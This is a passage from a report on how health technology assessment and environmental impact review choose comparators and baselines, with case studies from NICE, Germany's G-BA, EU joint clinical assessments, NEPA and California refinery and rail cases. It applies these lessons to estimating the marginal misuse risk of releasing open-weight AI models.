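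| New drug against old drug | £20,000 | 0.5 | £40,000 |

The figure of £12,000 is correct but misleading for a health service that already has the old drug, because patients could have had 2.0 of the new drug's QALYs from the old one for £10,000. The health service is deciding whether to spend another £20,000 on another half a QALY.

NICE normally regards an ICER below £25,000 as good value. Between £25,000 and £35,000, the committee gives more weight to other considerations, such as how certain the estimate is, and above £35,000 it needs an increasingly strong case. The new drug easily passes against no treatment but fails against the old drug. These limits replaced a range of £20,000 to £30,000 in April 2026. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, this was the first formal increase since NICE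 was founded in 1999. The limits therefore reflect political bargaining as well as economics. NICE expects the change to add three to five recommendations a year to the current 70 or so.

The limit exists because the NHS has a fixed budget, so paying for one treatment means giving up another. NICE also expresses this as a net health benefit:

*net health benefit = extra QALYs − (extra cost ÷ value placed on one QALY)*

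If a QALY is worth £25,000, replacing the old drug with the new one would gain 0.5 QALYs but take 0.8 QALYs from other care, for a net benefit of −0.3 QALYs.

The comparator also affects how much the company can charge. The company would have to cut its price to £27,500 to bring the ICER against the old drug down to £35,000, but could charge £87,500 for the same ICER against no treatment. If the old drug's patent expired and its price fell to £2,000, the new drug's ICER at the original price would rise from £40,000 to £56,000, although the new drug had not changed.

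### The WHO method: comparing with doing nothing

NICE's approach takes most existing care as given. In *Development of WHO Guidelines on Generalized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2000), Murray, Evans and colleagues proposed a different starting point for the World Health Organization (WHO). Analysts would estimate what would happen if a health system stopped a whole group of related treatments, then compare each treatment, old or new, with that situation.

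Suppose, in another invented example, that the existing treatment for a disease costs £60,000 and gives one QALY, while a new one costs £70,000 and gives 1.5. Compared with the existing treatment, the new one costs £10,000 more for an extra half a QALY. That is an ICER of £20,000, which is within NICE's limit. Compared with doing nothing, the new treatment costs about £46,700 per QALY and the existing one £60,000, so both are poor value. The new treatment meets the limit in the first comparison only because the existing treatment is such poor value.

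A health service that can't withdraw the old treatment should still switch to the new one. If it can withdraw the old treatment, it would do better to fund neither and spend the money elsewhere. NICE's rule about poor-value practice lets its committee raise this option, but only when it is already evaluating something new. The WHO method routinely examines existing practice. Its results are also easier to apply in other countries, because an ICER against current care depends on the care each country already provides.

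One drawback is that analysts can't observe a country without the treatments, so they have to model how the disease would progress, often from old data or from places with little health care. A minister who will never abolish the existing service may also find the result less useful than a comparison with next year's realistic options. The no-AI baseline has much the same strengths and weaknesses.

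### Germany's appropriate comparator therapy

In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which brings together doctors, hospitals and health insurers, chooses an "appropriate comparator therapy" for each new drug. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) usually assesses the evidence. The G-BA then decides whether the drug has an added benefit over that comparator, and price negotiations follow.

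IQWiG's *What is the appropriate comparator therapy (“zweckmäßige Vergleichstherapie“, zVT)?* sets out Germany's criteria for choosing a comparator. The comparator should reflect current medical knowledge and be the standard of care, preferably with confirmed benefits. A comparator drug should be approved for the disease, and statutory insurers must be able to pay for a non-drug comparator. Observation without active treatment can qualify. The German test therefore leans more towards what doctors ought to do than NICE's, which leans towards current practice.

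*Zweckmäßige Vergleichstherapie*, a paper by vfa, the association of research-based drug companies, describes the G-BA's choice of comparator as central to the whole procedure, because it determines whether a drug has an added benefit and is also a basis for the price negotiations. Companies can ask the G-BA for advice before they design their trials. The association wants the choice to be more reliable, which is understandable because companies have to commit to a comparator years before the assessment. But if the G-BA kept an outdated comparator because a trial had already begun, it would learn how the drug compares with care that patients no longer receive.

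German law also makes an exception for drugs for rare diseases. In its May decision on vorasidenib, a brain tumour drug, the G-BA (2026) noted that the law treats such a drug's added benefit as proven by its approval. That rule encourages companies to develop drugs for small groups of patients, but it provides no evidence about how vorasidenib compares with the alternative.

### Combining the requests of EU countries

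European Union member states assess the clinical evidence on some new drugs together under *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021). The rules have applied since January 2025, starting with new cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene therapy. Each country submits the comparisons it needs, and the assessors merge them into one set of PICOs. The joint clinical assessment describes the effects and the certainty of the evidence but gives no overall verdict. Each country still decides for itself on benefit, price and payment.

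When EUnetHTA 21, a group of national HTA bodies, consulted on its draft methods, some respondents wanted companies to help settle the assessment questions (PICOs) or to say what data were available. EUnetHTA 21's *Merged comment form D4.2* (2022) states that the scope is "Member State driven and not dependent on data availability", so a country can ask for a comparison that no trial has made.

Critics feared that this would produce too many questions to manage. *Access in all areas?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Comparative Effectiveness Research*, mentions industry warnings of thirty or more PICOs for one drug and an official exercise that produced thirteen. The first three assessments had fewer.

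| Drug | PICOs | PICOs with usable comparative evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tovorafenib, for a childhood brain tumour | 8 | 1 |
| Lurbinectedin with atezolizumab, for lung cancer | 1 | 1 |
| Tarlatamab, for lung cancer | 7 | 7, some of it very uncertain |

The two lung cancer drugs treat the same disease, but lurbinectedin has a narrow use, as a follow-on to initial treatment, and its main trial made the one comparison that countries wanted. Tarlatamab is for patients whose cancer has returned or progressed after platinum-based chemotherapy. According to pharmaphorum, its assessment had to cover four populations because countries disagreed about which patients might still respond to platinum and when doctors should try it again. Walker reports in *Second and third Joint Clinical Assessments published, addressing all Member State PICOs* that both assessments had comparative evidence for every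 question, but much of tarlatamab's came from indirect comparisons between separate trials.

Even when a trial includes the right comparator, an analysis can compare groups of patients who differ in other ways. In tarlatamab's main trial, doctors chose one of three older drugs for each patient before random assignment, in case that patient ended up in the control group. One analysis then compared everyone on tarlatamab with only the control patients who received topotecan. The assessors rejected it because doctors may have picked topotecan for a particular kind of patient, which would have made the two groups different from the start. They instead limited the comparison to patients for whom doctors had picked topotecan, in both groups. This kept the benefit of random assignment but left fewer patients to compare.

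The published reports list the final PICOs but give little detail about which country's request led to which question, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the assessors merged the requests.

### Evidence that is enough for a licence

The most common dispute arises when a company has tested its drug against a placebo, a dummy treatment. Suppose 30% of patients improve on placebo and 50% on the new drug. The new drug plainly works, but the trial can't show whether it works better than an existing drug. If 50% would also have improved on the existing drug, the new one adds nothing on this measure.

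The epilepsy drug perampanel ran into this problem in Germany. European regulators licensed it in 2012 based on three trials that added either perampanel or a placebo to the drugs patients were already taking. The G-BA wanted a comparison with adding one of two older drugs, lamotrigine or topiramate. Eisai, the manufacturer, could reasonably say that its trials reflected a real choice between adding a drug and leaving treatment unchanged. The G-BA replied, also reasonably, that a doctor whose patient still has seizures can add an older drug. In 2013 the G-BA found no proven added benefit, and Eisai suspended sales in Germany. German patients lost easy access to a drug that worked, although nobody had shown that it was worse than the alternatives.

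Tovorafenib had even less comparative evidence. According to EMA, its main study had 77 patients and did not compare the drug with a placebo or another medicine. In 40 patients, tumours shrank by at least a quarter. Tumours seldom shrink much on their own, so this is decent evidence that the drug has some effect. But the study provides little evidence of how the drug compares with dabrafenib plus trametinib, one of the comparators that countries requested.

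The company tried to fill the gap by comparing patients from separate studies. It gave more weight to tovorafenib patients who resembled those in the other study, so that the two groups matched on average. This uses up information, because a few heavily weighted patients come to dominate the result. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

*effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights*

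The comparison started with 12 patients, but weighting them reduced the effective sample size to 5.81. Twelve patients would have an effective sample size of about 5.9 if, for example, two of them each had six times the weight of each of the others. Even with weighting, the comparison couldn't adjust for important differences such as the tumour's location. The only statistically significant result was for the time before the disease got worse. It favoured the older combination, but with so few patients it is too weak to show that tovorafenib is inferior.

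The assessors excluded the company's evidence on one of the other seven questions, and the company had no comparative data on the remaining six. Member states endorsed the first report, the European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026), in April 2026. Each country then had to decide what to do about a drug for very ill children without knowing whether it was better than the alternatives. In Germany, the initial national assessment rejected the indirect comparison and relied mainly on the single study. The G-BA's final decision was due in November 2026.

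### The wrong comparator in Germany

Companies sometimes compare their drug with an active treatment other than the one the G-BA chose. Boehringer Ingelheim did this with the diabetes drug linagliptin. For patients already taking metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, the G-BA asked the company to compare adding linagliptin with adding a sulfonylurea, an old and cheap type of pill. The company's dossier instead compared linagliptin with sitagliptin, a drug in the same class as linagliptin that is newer and more expensive than sulfonylureas.

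Boehringer had a medical reason to object to sulfonylureas as the comparator, since they can push blood sugar dangerously low and many doctors had moved to the newer class. It also had a financial reason, because a generic comparator would lower the drug's price. The G-BA preferred the older drugs because they had a longer record. In 2012 it found no proven added benefit, by which time Boehringer and its partner Eli Lilly had decided not to launch the drug in Germany.

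The company then submitted a trial against glimepiride, a sulfonylurea, and in 2013 the G-BA again found no proven added benefit. This time IQWiG objected that doctors in the trial had raised the dose of glimepiride to push patients towards a strict blood sugar target, while linagliptin patients took a fixed dose. Low blood sugar in the glimepiride group might therefore have come from the strict target rather than the drug. Unequal elicitation causes the same problem in AI tests.

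Beate Wieseler, Natalie McGauran and Thomas Kaiser of IQWiG reported in the *BMJ* in 2019 that their institute had assessed 216 drugs between 2011 and 2017. It found no proof of an added benefit over standard care for 125 of them (58%). Those 125 include both drugs that had no suitable comparison and drugs that showed no advantage in a fair one. A health insurer can refuse to pay extra in either case, but a patient choosing between drugs would want to know which one applied.

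"No proven added benefit" therefore means that the evidence did not establish an added benefit, though the drug may still have one. In the German system, the company bears the consequences of missing evidence, and it can run a better trial. When an AI developer reports "no evidence of added risk" after an unsuitable comparison, everyone else is exposed to any risk the comparison missed.

### A cheap drug without a licence for the eye

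The longest-running dispute concerns wet age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Ranibizumab (Lucentis) and aflibercept (Eylea) are licensed to treat it. Bevacizumab (Avastin) works in a similar way but is licensed only for cancer. Doctors discovered that a pharmacy could divide one vial into many tiny doses for the eye, but Roche, which sells the drug, didn't seek a licence for this use.

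Ranibizumab can look worthwhile when the comparator is no treatment, because it saves people's sight. The result can change when the comparator is bevacizumab, a cheaper drug. In a British court case that began in 2017, bevacizumab cost about £28 an injection, while ranibizumab had a list price of £551. At those prices, a year of monthly injections costs £6,276 more with ranibizumab. If the two drugs work equally well, that extra money buys no extra health, so ranibizumab would not be good value at any cost-effectiveness threshold.

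The evidence on effectiveness soon became strong. In 2011 a publicly funded American trial of about 1,200 patients found that after a year, patients gained 8.0 letters on an eye chart with monthly bevacizumab and 8.5 with monthly ranibizumab. Serious adverse events were more common with bevacizumab (24% against 19%), so the manufacturers could argue that it was less safe. A Cochrane review led by Lorenzo Moja pooled nine trials in 2014 and found no clear difference in safety. A 2018 NICE guideline reported no clinically significant differences in effectiveness or safety between the drugs.

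The manufacturers also argued that if health systems can substitute an unlicensed drug to save money, companies have less reason to carry out the expensive trials, controlled production and continued monitoring that a licence requires. Twelve local NHS bodies in the north of England nevertheless decided to offer bevacizumab as the preferred treatment, hoping to save up to £13.5 million a year. Bayer and Novartis, which market the licensed drugs, took them to court but lost in the High Court in 2018 and in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

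The rulings allowed the NHS bodies to offer bevacizumab but did not decide whether it had to be the comparator in a NICE evaluation. NICE's current rules allow it as a comparator if it is established practice, and the committee then considers how good the evidence is for the unlicensed use. Under IQWiG's description of the German criteria, a comparator drug should be approved for the disease, so bevacizumab would normally be excluded. Because of this difference, two assessment bodies could reach opposite conclusions about ranibizumab's value from the same trials.

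NICE's rule is the better guide to what the health service would gain, but a company can help to keep a strong comparator out of established practice by not applying for a licence. Doctors were slow to adopt bevacizumab partly because it had no licence, and it had no licence partly because its maker didn't apply for one. In 2024 regulators in the EU and the UK licensed a version of bevacizumab made for the eye by another company, Outlook Therapeutics, but the divided vials are still unlicensed for that use.

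### Applying these rules to AI

The most useful practice to borrow is having a named decision-maker who isn't selling the product. OpenAI chose the comparators for gpt-oss, ran most of the tests and decided whether to release the model. An outside body could improve on this without running any tests. It could publish a scope that defines the population (say, people with a biology degree but no experience with viruses) and the outcome (success at a specified laboratory task). The scope would also name the comparators and set how much effort testers must put into each. Rival developers could comment on the draft, as rival drug companies do at NICE.

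The scope would have to define the comparator by a rule, because a list of models soon goes out of date. It might require comparison with every open-weight model that was available 30 days before release and scored within a set margin of the best. Such a rule would have settled whether to include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out during the gpt-oss study. NICE's longer consultation alone takes 28 days, so a regulator would probably have to write one scope for a whole class of models and update it regularly.

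Writing the scope without regard to the available data would also show readers which questions lack a usable answer. Readers can see seven such questions in the tovorafenib assessment, whereas in a developer's safety report they mostly see the tests the developer chose to run. If someone had required a comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models on hacking, the missing comparison would have appeared as an unanswered question.

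NICE does not use provisionally funded drugs as comparators. An AI baseline should still include open-weight models, many of which have never passed any outside assessment, because nobody can withdraw published weights the way the NHS can stop paying for a provisional drug. A comparison without those models would not show what the next release changes.

The analogy has a more basic flaw, which is that the two products have different kinds of users. Patients take a drug to get better, so an assessor can reasonably ask how much the average patient gains. People who misuse a model intend to harm others, and they hide their identity and switch to whichever tool serves them best. Suppose 100 people attempt a crime, and a new model raises the chance of success from 10% to 60% for two of them and does nothing for the rest. The average uplift is one percentage point, but those two may account for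 most of the added danger. NICE can recommend a drug for only the patients who benefit, but a developer can rarely identify the two dangerous users beforehand and can't exclude them once it has published the weights.

AI also has no equivalent of a payer whose decision applies to everyone. When NICE recommends a drug, the NHS has to fund it, normally within three months, and when NICE refuses, most patients in England go without. Its choice of comparator is tied to a decision it can enforce. The joint European assessments are closer to the situation in AI, because countries share the evidence and decide separately. But each country's decision still holds within its borders, so if Germany declines to pay for a drug, German insurers don't pay for it even if France buys it. If one country forbids the release of a model's weights, people there can still download them once a developer in another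 country publishes them.

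## How environmental review sets its baseline

An environmental impact assessment predicts how a proposed project, such as a road or a refinery, would affect its surroundings. Officials read it before deciding whether to approve the project. Like a drug assessment, it estimates a difference, so it has to describe what would happen without the project as well as with it. If a lake is already getting dirtier, attributing all the pollution to a new factory is as misleading as attributing none of it.

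Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to publish such a report, called an environmental impact statement, before taking or approving a major action that would significantly affect the environment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, the law aims to make agencies consider the damage and to inform the public about it. An agency that has written an adequate report may still approve a harmful project. Opponents therefore tend to challenge the report, and often its baseline, so judges have had to decide which baselines are acceptable.

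### The no-action alternative

An impact statement compares the proposal with several alternatives, including "no action". The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, gives this phrase two meanings in its memo *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981).

The first applies when an agency revises something it already does, such as managing a forest. "No action" then means continuing under the present plan. If the present plan lets companies log 1,000 hectares a year and the new one would let them log 1,200, the effect of the new plan is an extra 200 hectares of logging a year. The Council rejected a comparison with no management at all as "a useless academic exercise". The WHO takes the opposite approach to health care and starts by assuming that the existing treatments are not in place.

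The second meaning of "no action" applies when someone wants to build something new, and it means that the project does not go ahead. The agency also has to count what other people would predictably do if it refused permission. In the Council's example, a company that can't get permission for a railway to its site builds a road and sends trucks instead. If, to use invented figures, the railway would emit 100 tonnes of pollution a year and the trucks 150, the railway would add 100 tonnes compared with an empty valley but reduce pollution by 50 tonnes compared with the trucks.

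The word "predictable" matters because any applicant can claim that something worse will happen if its application is turned down. Federal agencies have had to defend a similar claim in court when leasing land for coal mines.

The Council also required a no-action analysis even when a court or Congress had ordered the agency to act. The analysis gives decision-makers a benchmark for the size of each effect, and Congress might change its mind after reading it.

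### What US law requires now

The Council has since withdrawn the 1981 memo, and most of the rules it explained are gone too. Congress amended NEPA in 2023. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, the amended law limits the discussion of environmental effects to those that are "reasonably foreseeable". The amendments also added the no-action alternative to the statute. Agencies must now analyse any negative environmental effects of not going ahead. An agency considering a wind farm, for instance, would have to discuss the pollution from the power stations that would keep running without it.

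The Council's regulations, which had governed how agencies carried out the law since 1978, no longer exist. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) traces their end to a 2024 appeals court decision that the Council had never had the power to issue binding rules, followed by President Trump's January 2025 order to rescind them. The Council removed them that April and made the removal final in January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury describes a decentralized system in which each agency mainly follows its own procedures. Agencies must still do a no-action analysis, but no binding government-wide rule defines it.

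The other big change came from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven counties in Utah wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote an impact statement of over 3,600 pages. The statement covered in detail the effects of building and running the line. It also noted that the line could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse either. An appeal court threw out the approval because that analysis was incomplete.

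The Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0, although three justices agreed only with the result. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study. He also wrote that an agency need not study other projects that are separate in time or place, even if they are foreseeable and would not happen without the project under review, especially when the agency has no power over them, as the railway board has none over oil wells. He added that a flawed environmental impact statement is not always a reason to cancel an approval if the agency would probably have made the same decision with a better one.

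Kavanaugh argued that earlier courts had let opponents use NEPA to delay projects, including wind and solar farms, and had frightened agencies into writing ever longer reports. The 2023 amendments also aim to shorten reviews, limiting an ordinary statement to 150 pages and two years. But the narrower scope also affects the baseline. In the Council's 1981 example, an agency had to count the trucks that would run if it refused a railway. *Seven County* lets an agency that approves a railway ignore the wells others would drill as a result. Trucks already carry the Uinta Basin's oil over mountain roads, so an agency that counted the trucks but not the wells would credit the railway with replacing the trucks and leave out the pollution from any extra oil. A court might still find this comparison unreasonable, but it would start out inclined to accept the agency's choice.

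### The European rule

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, as amended in 2014, requires the report to describe the current state of the environment, called the baseline scenario. The report must also outline how that environment would probably evolve without the project, as far as its authors can assess natural changes with reasonable effort.

A marsh on an eroding coast shows why it is useful to compare a project with both present conditions and the likely future without it. The marsh covers 100 hectares today and would shrink to 60 in twenty years if left alone. A proposed harbour would destroy part of it, but the harbour wall would slow the erosion, leaving 70 hectares after the same period. That is 30 hectares less than today, which is the change local people would see, but 10 hectares more than without the harbour, which is the harbour's effect. A reader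 given only one of these figures could easily mistake it for the other.

The second description depends on a forecast, and its writers need only make a reasonable effort, so they have some room to keep it vague. The reference to natural changes also makes it less clear how far they must predict what people will do, such as building houses nearby.

### What a refinery may emit and what it does emit

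The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires a full environmental impact report only if a project may have a significant effect, so the choice of baseline can determine whether one is needed. That was the issue in the California Supreme Court's *Communities for a Better Environment v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2010).

ConocoPhillips ran a refinery in Wilmington, a part of Los Angeles where about 400 acres of industrial plant border homes and shops. New rules to clean up diesel exhaust required the refinery to make fuel with much less sulphur. Removing the sulphur took more steam, which meant running four boilers and a small power plant harder. The boilers and power plant emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and aggravate lung disease. The project would therefore reduce pollution from diesel vehicles but might increase it around the refinery.

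The South Coast district, which regulates air pollution in the area, estimated that the project would add 237 to 456 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day, above its published threshold of 55 pounds for a significant increase. It still concluded that the project could not have a significant effect, because 201 to 420 of those pounds came from steam equipment that would stay within its existing permits. The district treated everything the permits allowed as part of the baseline.

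| Baseline for the steam equipment | Increase due to the project (pounds a day) | Above the 55-pound threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The most its permits allowed | 36 | No |
| What it actually emitted | 237 to 456 | Yes |

All seven judges rejected the district's permit baseline, which assumed that all four boilers ran at full power at once. In normal operation, a boiler ran at its maximum only when another was down for maintenance. The court explained that the district had made an "illusory" comparison by comparing the project with what could happen, and that this hid an increase the district itself had calculated.

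ConocoPhillips reasonably argued that it already had permission to run each boiler at the permitted level, and that owners who have spent money relying on a permit normally keep the rights it gives them. The court answered that the permits gave the company no right to a particular amount of pollution, and that nobody was proposing to take the boilers away. The company was asking to do something new. Even if its rights had ruled out some remedy, the public would still be entitled to an honest estimate of the effects. The district could then require cleaner equipment, refuse the project, or approve it and explain why other considerations outweighed the harm.

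California courts apply the same rule when actual conditions are worse than the law allows. The California Supreme Court cited earlier cases in which the baseline included land damaged by illegal mining and an airport that had expanded without a required permit. Although this could reward a company that breaks the rules first and applies for approval later, a review is meant to predict what a new project will change, and other laws deal with past violations.

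The judges left it to the district to decide how to measure actual emissions that vary with the season and the oil market. They warned that a company might run its equipment harder for a while just to raise its baseline. The choice of measure can decide whether a project exceeds the threshold, as in this invented example, where the result depends on which days the reviewers compare.

| Days compared | Before (pounds) | After (pounds) | Change |
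|---|---|---|---|
| Average day with average day | 300 | 360 | +60 |
| Busy day with busy day | 380 | 400 | +20 |
| Busy day before, average day after | 380 | 360 | −20 |

Either of the first two can be right, depending on whether long-term exposure or the worst days do more harm. The third is wrong because it mixes two measures. Perkins Coie's *How Much Leeway Does a Lead Agency Have* (2020) reports that a court of appeal later let the same district use "near-peak" emissions as the baseline for another refinery. CEQA Developments' *Back to CEQA Basics* (2020) quotes the court as holding that the baseline must reflect actual conditions but that no single method of measuring them is required.

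A test of what an open-weight model can do resembles the refinery's permits, because it shows the most that people could get from the model rather than what they are getting. In the invented crime from the start of this report, 1,000 people each make one attempt a year. The success rate is 2% without AI, 9% with the best open-weight model and 10% with the new one. If everyone already used the open-weight model, the new one would add 10 successes a year. But if only 200 people use the open-weight model, because it is awkward to set up, and the rest use no AI, there are 34 successes a year. If the new model is easier to use and 600 people adopt it, including those 200, there will be 68. The release then adds 34 successes a year, more than three times the increase estimated from the models' abilities alone.

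Actual use is the better baseline for common crimes like fraud, where many of the people involved won't go to much trouble. The case for using what people could do as the baseline is stronger when the worry is a few determined attackers. They can start using an open-weight model the day they need it, whereas the refinery had no realistic prospect of running all its boilers at full power.

### When a forecast may replace the present

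Three years later, the California Supreme Court considered a different kind of hypothetical baseline in *Neighbors for Smart Rail v. Exposition Metro Line Construction Authority* (2013). A public authority planned to extend a light-rail line from Culver City to Santa Monica, crossing several streets at ground level. It began its review in 2007 and approved the line in 2010. To judge the effects on traffic and air quality, it compared projected conditions in 2030 with and without the line. It did not use conditions in 2007, or those expected when trains started running, as its baseline.

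The authority argued that the line was meant to meet long-term needs, and that 2007 traffic conditions would no longer hold by the time the line was fully in use. A local group objected that the report did not cover the years in between.

Four of the seven judges agreed with the group about the rule. An agency may always add a comparison with a forecast future. It may leave out the comparison with existing conditions only if it can show that this comparison would be misleading or would tell readers nothing useful. Justice Werdegar, who wrote the main opinion, gave several reasons:

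- People are entitled to know what they will have to put up with in the early years, even if the project improves matters later.
- Reviewers can measure the present, but they have to model the future, and small errors grow. If traffic increases by 1% a year for 23 years, it ends up 26% higher. At 1.5% a year, it ends up 41% higher.
- Residents can check a description of their own streets. In a forecast, as one outside brief put it, "the environment is what the statisticians say it is".
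- An agency that could choose any year could pick one in which other changes would hide the harm.

"Existing conditions" need not mean conditions on the day the review began. If a tower is already going up next door, a report on a new office building can include the tower's shadow in its baseline. A transport agency planning a new line can use the conditions it expects on opening day, since the analysis would still cover every year the line will run.

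The present can also be a misleading baseline. The South Coast district, which had lost the refinery case, gave an example in a brief. A factory emits 1,000 pounds of a pollutant a day, and existing regulations and newer vehicles will bring that down to 500 by 2020 if nothing else changes. The owner proposes a project that will emit 750. That is 250 pounds less than the present level, but 250 pounds, or 50 percent, more than the level expected in 2020, because the project cancels part of a reduction that would have happened without it.

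Justice Baxter thought the majority's rule was wasteful. He argued that a realistic forecast should be enough if it lets people make an informed decision, and that requiring agencies to justify leaving out present conditions would invite lawsuits and delay projects that help the environment. The rail line was one such project. His objection has some force, but the extra work is modest. The authority had already measured congestion at the junctions in 2007 and 2008.

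The group lost the case even though the court accepted its argument about the rule. Perkins Coie's *California Supreme Court Redefines Baseline* (2013) describes the decision as an unusual 3-3-1 split. Werdegar and two colleagues found that the mistake had made no practical difference, and Baxter's side saw no mistake, so six judges voted to let the approval stand. The authority had studied more than a hundred combinations of junction and rush hour for 2030, and in most of them the line would reduce delays or have no effect. At one junction the average morning delay would rise from 34.2 to 49.0 seconds, but the authority counted an increase as significant only if it took the delay past 55 seconds or added at least four seconds where the delay was already that long. None of the increases met that test, and the judges saw no reason to expect worse results with the lighter traffic of 2007.

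California wrote both of these decisions into its official guidelines in 2018. Under the guidelines, a baseline may not include conditions that a permit allows but that have never occurred. An agency may use conditions in the distant future as its sole baseline only if it provides the justification that the court required.

AI developers face the second issue when they expect a rival to publish an equally capable model soon. Suppose the best open-weight model today gives a 5% success rate, the new one gives 10%, and a rival's equivalent is six months away. A comparison with the rival's expected model shows no added risk. But with 1,000 attempts a year, spread evenly, the release would lead to 25 extra successes before the rival's model arrived, or 50 if the rival took a year. It is sensible to report the comparison with today's models first and the forecast beside it. If a developer has announced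 a date for publishing a model's weights, that model is like the tower under construction, and another developer planning to release after that date can fairly include it in the baseline. A model that people only expect someone to build is more of a forecast, like the traffic of 2030.

The factory example also has a counterpart in AI. If software companies are about to fix many of the flaws that today's models can exploit, the baseline risk will fall. A new model that keeps the risk at today's level would then cancel that improvement.

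### Adding up individually small projects

Each of the California cases concerned a single project. If ten refineries each add 50 pounds of pollution a day, each one passes a threshold of 55 pounds, but together they add 500. Cumulative effects analysis is meant to catch this. In a footnote, the California Supreme Court describes it as a study of a project's effects together with those of other projects that cause related impacts.

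In California, the analysis has roughly four steps:

1. Choose the thing that could suffer, such as the air in a valley or the fish in a river.
2. List the past, present and probable future projects that affect it, or take the total from an official forecast.
3. Estimate their combined effect.
4. If the combined effect is significant, decide whether this project's share of it is large enough to matter.

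Reviewers can go wrong by looking only at the percentage a project adds. A project that adds 50 pounds of pollution to air that already receives 100,000 contributes 0.05%, which looks trivial. By that reasoning, the next source becomes easier to approve as the air gets dirtier. In 1990 a California appeal court rejected a report that had reasoned this way about a coal-fired power plant in Hanford. The court wanted to know whether the valley, which already had serious smog, could take any more pollution. A small addition may matter more when the total is near or above the level at which people fall ill.

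US federal law used to require something similar. Under the Council's 1978 regulations, a cumulative impact was the effect of an action combined with the effects of other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever took them, and minor actions could be significant together. Neither that definition nor the rest of the regulations is still in force. Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) reports that the Council told agencies in non-binding guidance in September 2025 that NEPA does not require them to analyse other projects separate in time or place. Agencies may still choose to do so. In the EU, the report must still cover how a project's effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects.

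The effects of AI releases add up less simply than pollution, where the smoke from five refineries all goes into the same air. If five developers each publish a model in the same month, and each model on its own would raise the success rate of a crime from 9% to 10%, the total increase is probably close to one percentage point, because most criminals will use only one of the five. The total could still exceed one point if each model is good at a different part of the crime or attracts users the others would not have reached.

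Successive releases are more like the refineries. If the success rate rises by one percentage point with each of ten releases, it goes from 9% to 19%, but no developer has reported a marginal risk above one point. Ecologists know a related problem, in which each generation takes the depleted nature it grew up with as normal. A cumulative review would compare the situation after all ten releases with the situation before the first. A government is better placed to do this than a developer, which usually doesn't know what its rivals are about to release and can't control those releases even if it does.

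Developers could cite *Seven County* to argue against such a review, since each release is a separate project by a separate company. But the Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that other agencies regulate drilling and refining. A government would need to check that somebody was responsible for the other AI models before it ignored them.

### What reviewers can measure

Opponents of the refinery project could challenge the district because it had published its estimate of the increase, its threshold and its choice of baseline. Anyone could compare the estimated 420 pounds with the threshold of 55 and ask how the district had accounted for the difference. If AI developers published the same three things, their claims of low marginal risk would be just as open to challenge.

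The first of the three is much harder to produce for AI. Engineers can calculate a boiler's emissions from the fuel it burns or measure them at the chimney. Misuse of AI is mostly hidden, because criminals don't report which model they used and developers can't monitor the use of open-weight models. So one of Werdegar's main reasons for preferring existing conditions, that people can measure them directly, doesn't apply well to AI.

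Actual use would often be the more realistic baseline for AI assessors, but they tend to compare what models could do because that is far easier to measure. The California judges rejected that kind of comparison in a case where better figures were available. For AI, assessors may have nothing better than a range. They could calculate the marginal risk twice, first assuming that every attacker already uses the best open-weight model and then assuming that hardly any do, and publish both results.

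Some evidence can narrow the range. Developers of hosted models can count the accounts they ban, although this includes only the users they caught. Police sometimes find chat logs on a suspect's computer. Download counts show how widely an open-weight model has spread, but they include researchers, businesses and automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly.

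## When "someone else would supply it" holds and when it fails

If a developer withholds a model, people who wanted to misuse it may use another one. Developers make this point when they want to release a model or relax its safeguards, and some have written it into their safety policies. How well it justifies either decision depends on what those people would do without the model.

The argument is strongest when anyone can already download a model that is nearly as good. In the invented example, 1,000 people attempt a crime each year, and 10% succeed with the new model or 9% with the best open-weight one. If everyone who is denied the new model downloads the other, withholding it prevents only ten of 100 successful crimes, and researchers, hospitals and small firms lose access to a better model. Releasing the model with safeguards instead takes money and staff time, and the safeguards sometimes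 block legitimate work. Criminals turned away by a strict hosted service may also switch to running open weights on private machines, where nobody monitors them.

Williams and colleagues criticize how companies use this argument but agree that it is intuitively reasonable. A company may well ask why it should pay for measures that don't make the world appreciably safer. They also point out that strict safeguards may put a company at a disadvantage against less careful rivals, a motive that the companies' policies leave out.

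### How complete the substitution has to be

Substitution is the extent to which people denied one option would use another to the same effect. Let *s* be the share of the new model's misusers who would otherwise use the other model, and suppose that the rest would use no AI. Then:

*added success per misuser = p_new − [s × p_other + (1 − s) × p_none]*

Here *p_new*, *p_other* and *p_none* are the success rates with the new model, with the other model and with no AI. The part in square brackets is the baseline. With the invented rates of 10%, 9% and 2%, the results are:

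| Share who would use the other model (s) | Baseline | Added success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 80% | 7.6% | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4.5 points |
| 0% | 2.0% | 8.0 points |

Rearranging the formula separates two sources of added risk:

*added success per misuser = (p_new − p_other) + (1 − s) × (p_other − p_none)*

Part of the added risk comes from the gap in ability between the model and the alternative, which a developer can estimate by testing both. The rest comes from people who would not have used the alternative. If the two models are equally good, all the added risk comes from these people, and comparing test scores can't detect it.

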